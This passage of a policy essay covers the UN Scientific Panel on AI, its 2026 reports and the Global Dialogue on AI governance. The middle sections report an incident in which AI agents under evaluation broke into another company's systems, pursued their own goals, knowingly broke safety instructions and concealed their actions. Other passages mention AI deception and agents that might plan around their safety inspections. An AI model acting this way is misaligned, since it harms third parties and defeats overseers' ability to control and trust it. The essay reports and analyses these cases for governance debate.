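Loss of control ranked low, but 42% is a large share for something that might get much worse within a year and a half. Malicious use by non-state groups, which could include an engineered pandemic, ranked fourth, so the respondents did not dismiss every route to catastrophe.

Respondents to the survey also could not record how large a harm might be. Somebody who feared both disinformation and human extinction could give each the maximum score of 5, even though extinction would be far worse. OECD staff, by contrast, had asked their experts to weigh the size of each effect. Respondents who had trained or developed AI systems were about as concerned overall as the others, so a lack of technical knowledge probably does not explain the ranking.

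Among the experts who were very concerned about unintended harms, one in six expected AI agents to have some of the most surprising or significant effects on risk by 2025. Their prediction was slightly early, since the survey's 18 months ended in November 2025 and the incident that the UN Scientific Panel chose for its first brief happened the following summer.

### A panel and a forum

In September 2024, governments agreed to create a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI as part of the Global Digital Compact, which Guterres had proposed. The General Assembly established both without a vote on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325.

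The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes an annual report on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and can publish shorter briefs on emerging issues. Its work must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", according to its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). It can report that a safeguard often fails, for example, but should not tell governments which law to pass. UN staff support the panel but don't direct its science. The panel's findings don't need UN approval, so a government that objects to a statement about catastrophic risk has no formal way to mark it as disputed.

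At the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, governments discuss the panel's work with companies, academics and civil society. The advisory body wanted two meetings a year, one focused more on risks, and suggested that governments use them to share information about serious AI incidents. The first two meetings are instead ten months apart, in July 2026 and May 2027. The first lasted two days, which had to cover catastrophic risk and every other subject.

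Resolution 79/325 limits the panel to non-military AI, although the advisory body had written about military uses and called for a red line against letting AI select and engage targets autonomously. The panel can assess a commercial model that escapes its developer's control or helps a terrorist make a pathogen, but it cannot report on AI in nuclear command systems, even though a failure there could kill more people than almost any civilian accident. It may also struggle to explain why governments take risks with civilian models if part of the reason is military rivalry.

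The agreement of August 2025 did not last until the panel started work. The United States and Paraguay voted against appointing its members, and 74 other governments abstained or did not vote. The vote let the panel begin, whereas under a strict consensus rule the American objection could have stopped the appointments. But the United States has more leading laboratories than any other country, and the panel has no power to make them share information.

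### The preliminary report of July 2026

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its members' terms began. According to the report's web page, its central warning is that current safeguards are not keeping pace with AI's capabilities. The findings cover seven areas, including health and education, the economy, human rights, and child safety, so catastrophic risk is only part of the report.

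The co-chairs gave catastrophic risk more prominence. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports that Bengio cited growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI when he said that science could not guarantee against catastrophic harm. He thought such harm could come from AI "on its own" or from malicious users, which covers both of the main risks on the Bletchley agenda. In 2023 the advisory body had mentioned an existential threat but added that people disputed how to assess it. Bengio's wording shifts the burden of proof by starting from the fact that nobody could rule out a catastrophe, much as Price recommends.

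These comments appeared in a press release, and 40 experts from different fields might not have chosen the same words. News organizations still made them the main story, as in the Reuters report *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026), published by The Express Tribune.

The same story reported the panel's finding that the complexity of tasks AI can handle doubles every four to seven months. If that pace continued, AI would be handling tasks roughly three to six times as complex after the ten months between the first and second Dialogues. An annual report could be badly out of date within months, so the panel's power to publish briefs between reports is valuable.

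### Geneva and the governments' response

Governments received the report at the first Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI* described it as the first global, independent scientific assessment of AI and said a fuller one would follow in 2027. The UN news service's preview of the meeting, republished by Global Issues as *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026), opened by asking whether AI could benefit everyone without causing "catastrophic harm". The General Assembly's two resolutions of 2024 had not mentioned catastrophe, so even this question was a change in how the UN introduced the subject to the public.

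According to UN News (2026), Guterres told governments "do not wait" at the report's launch and said they could no longer claim not to have known. Governments could do little more than discuss that advice at the Dialogue, which was not a treaty negotiation. The panel intended its report as a common scientific starting point for the discussion.

Governments took different positions on AI in the months that followed. President Trump rejected international regulation of AI, while President Xi and Prime Minister Burnham called for AI to remain under human control. All three had other reasons for their positions, so the positions are weak evidence of what any government thought of the panel's findings.

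### The September brief on AI agents

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The UN Scientific Panel devoted its first thematic brief to the breach and released an advance version on 21 September, as world leaders were arriving for the General Assembly.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI examined the incident as evidence about loss of control. Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The International AI Safety Report describes much the same conditions. OpenAI was still testing the agents at the time, but the systems they entered belonged to another company.

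The panel's immediate lesson from the incident was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. Its more serious lesson was that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. Better security would help with both problems but would not eliminate the second, because a company could isolate its tests properly and still release an agent that had learned to conceal its actions.

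Whether the incident counts as loss of control depends on the definition. The panel's definition is broad, but the safety report's is narrower and would probably exclude the incident because people were able to stop the agents. The panel wrote that the risk factors for loss of control had come together. It did not predict a severe case, but it also refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence that such systems will stay controllable.

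A single incident cannot show how often agents behave this way. Bengio replied that this one was "not an isolated observation of misaligned goals", and the panel compared it with wider research on misaligned agents. Even so, the case gave the UN a real breach at a named company to cite when discussing misaligned goals. Earlier advocates had pointed to a boat in a video game, and officials had no comparable real case in 2019.

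The panel looked first to aviation, medicine and cybersecurity for remedies. Qinghua Lu, a member who works on AI engineering, said those fields had learned to manage dangerous systems through incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layers of safeguards. She warned that these methods might not be enough for agents that are harder to monitor. The panel thought that future agents, unlike aircraft, might understand their safety inspections and plan around them.

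The panel also suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, the principle that states respond together to threats against any of them. The Security Council has the main responsibility for such threats at the UN. The panel can study only non-military AI, but its analysis led it towards a subject that governments have mostly kept separate from its work.

### Advice without obligations

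The advisory body had ranked seven possible functions of international AI governance from institutionally softest to hardest. The first was looking ahead and building scientific consensus, and the second was making different countries' rules compatible. Reporting and peer review came sixth, and setting and enforcing norms came last. By December 2026 the UN had a panel for the first function and a forum that might help with the second. It had no inspectors for frontier AI and no treaty for them to enforce. The OECD had better information and a clause on overriding AI systems, but its principles were still voluntary.

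Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, called the realities in the panel's July report "impossible to set aside", according to the UN. Governments are legally free to ignore the panel's findings, which create no duty to test a model, report an incident or delay a release.

Scientific advice can lead to binding rules, as it did on climate change. Governments created the UN climate panel in 1988 and adopted a framework treaty four years later, though binding limits on emissions came only with the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. The advisory body took the climate panel as a model because shared scientific understanding makes agreement easier. But at the pace of progress that the UN Scientific Panel reported, the complexity of the tasks AI can do would double between seven and twelve times in four years.

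Governments could also act on the 2024 thresholds. The first is the prospect of an uncontrollable system, and the panel's finding that nobody can be sure of keeping AI agents under control comes close to meeting it. A government that shared this view could ask the General Assembly to open talks on an agency, and a majority could approve the request even if the United States voted against it. The agency would still need access to laboratories in California, which it could not get without American consent.
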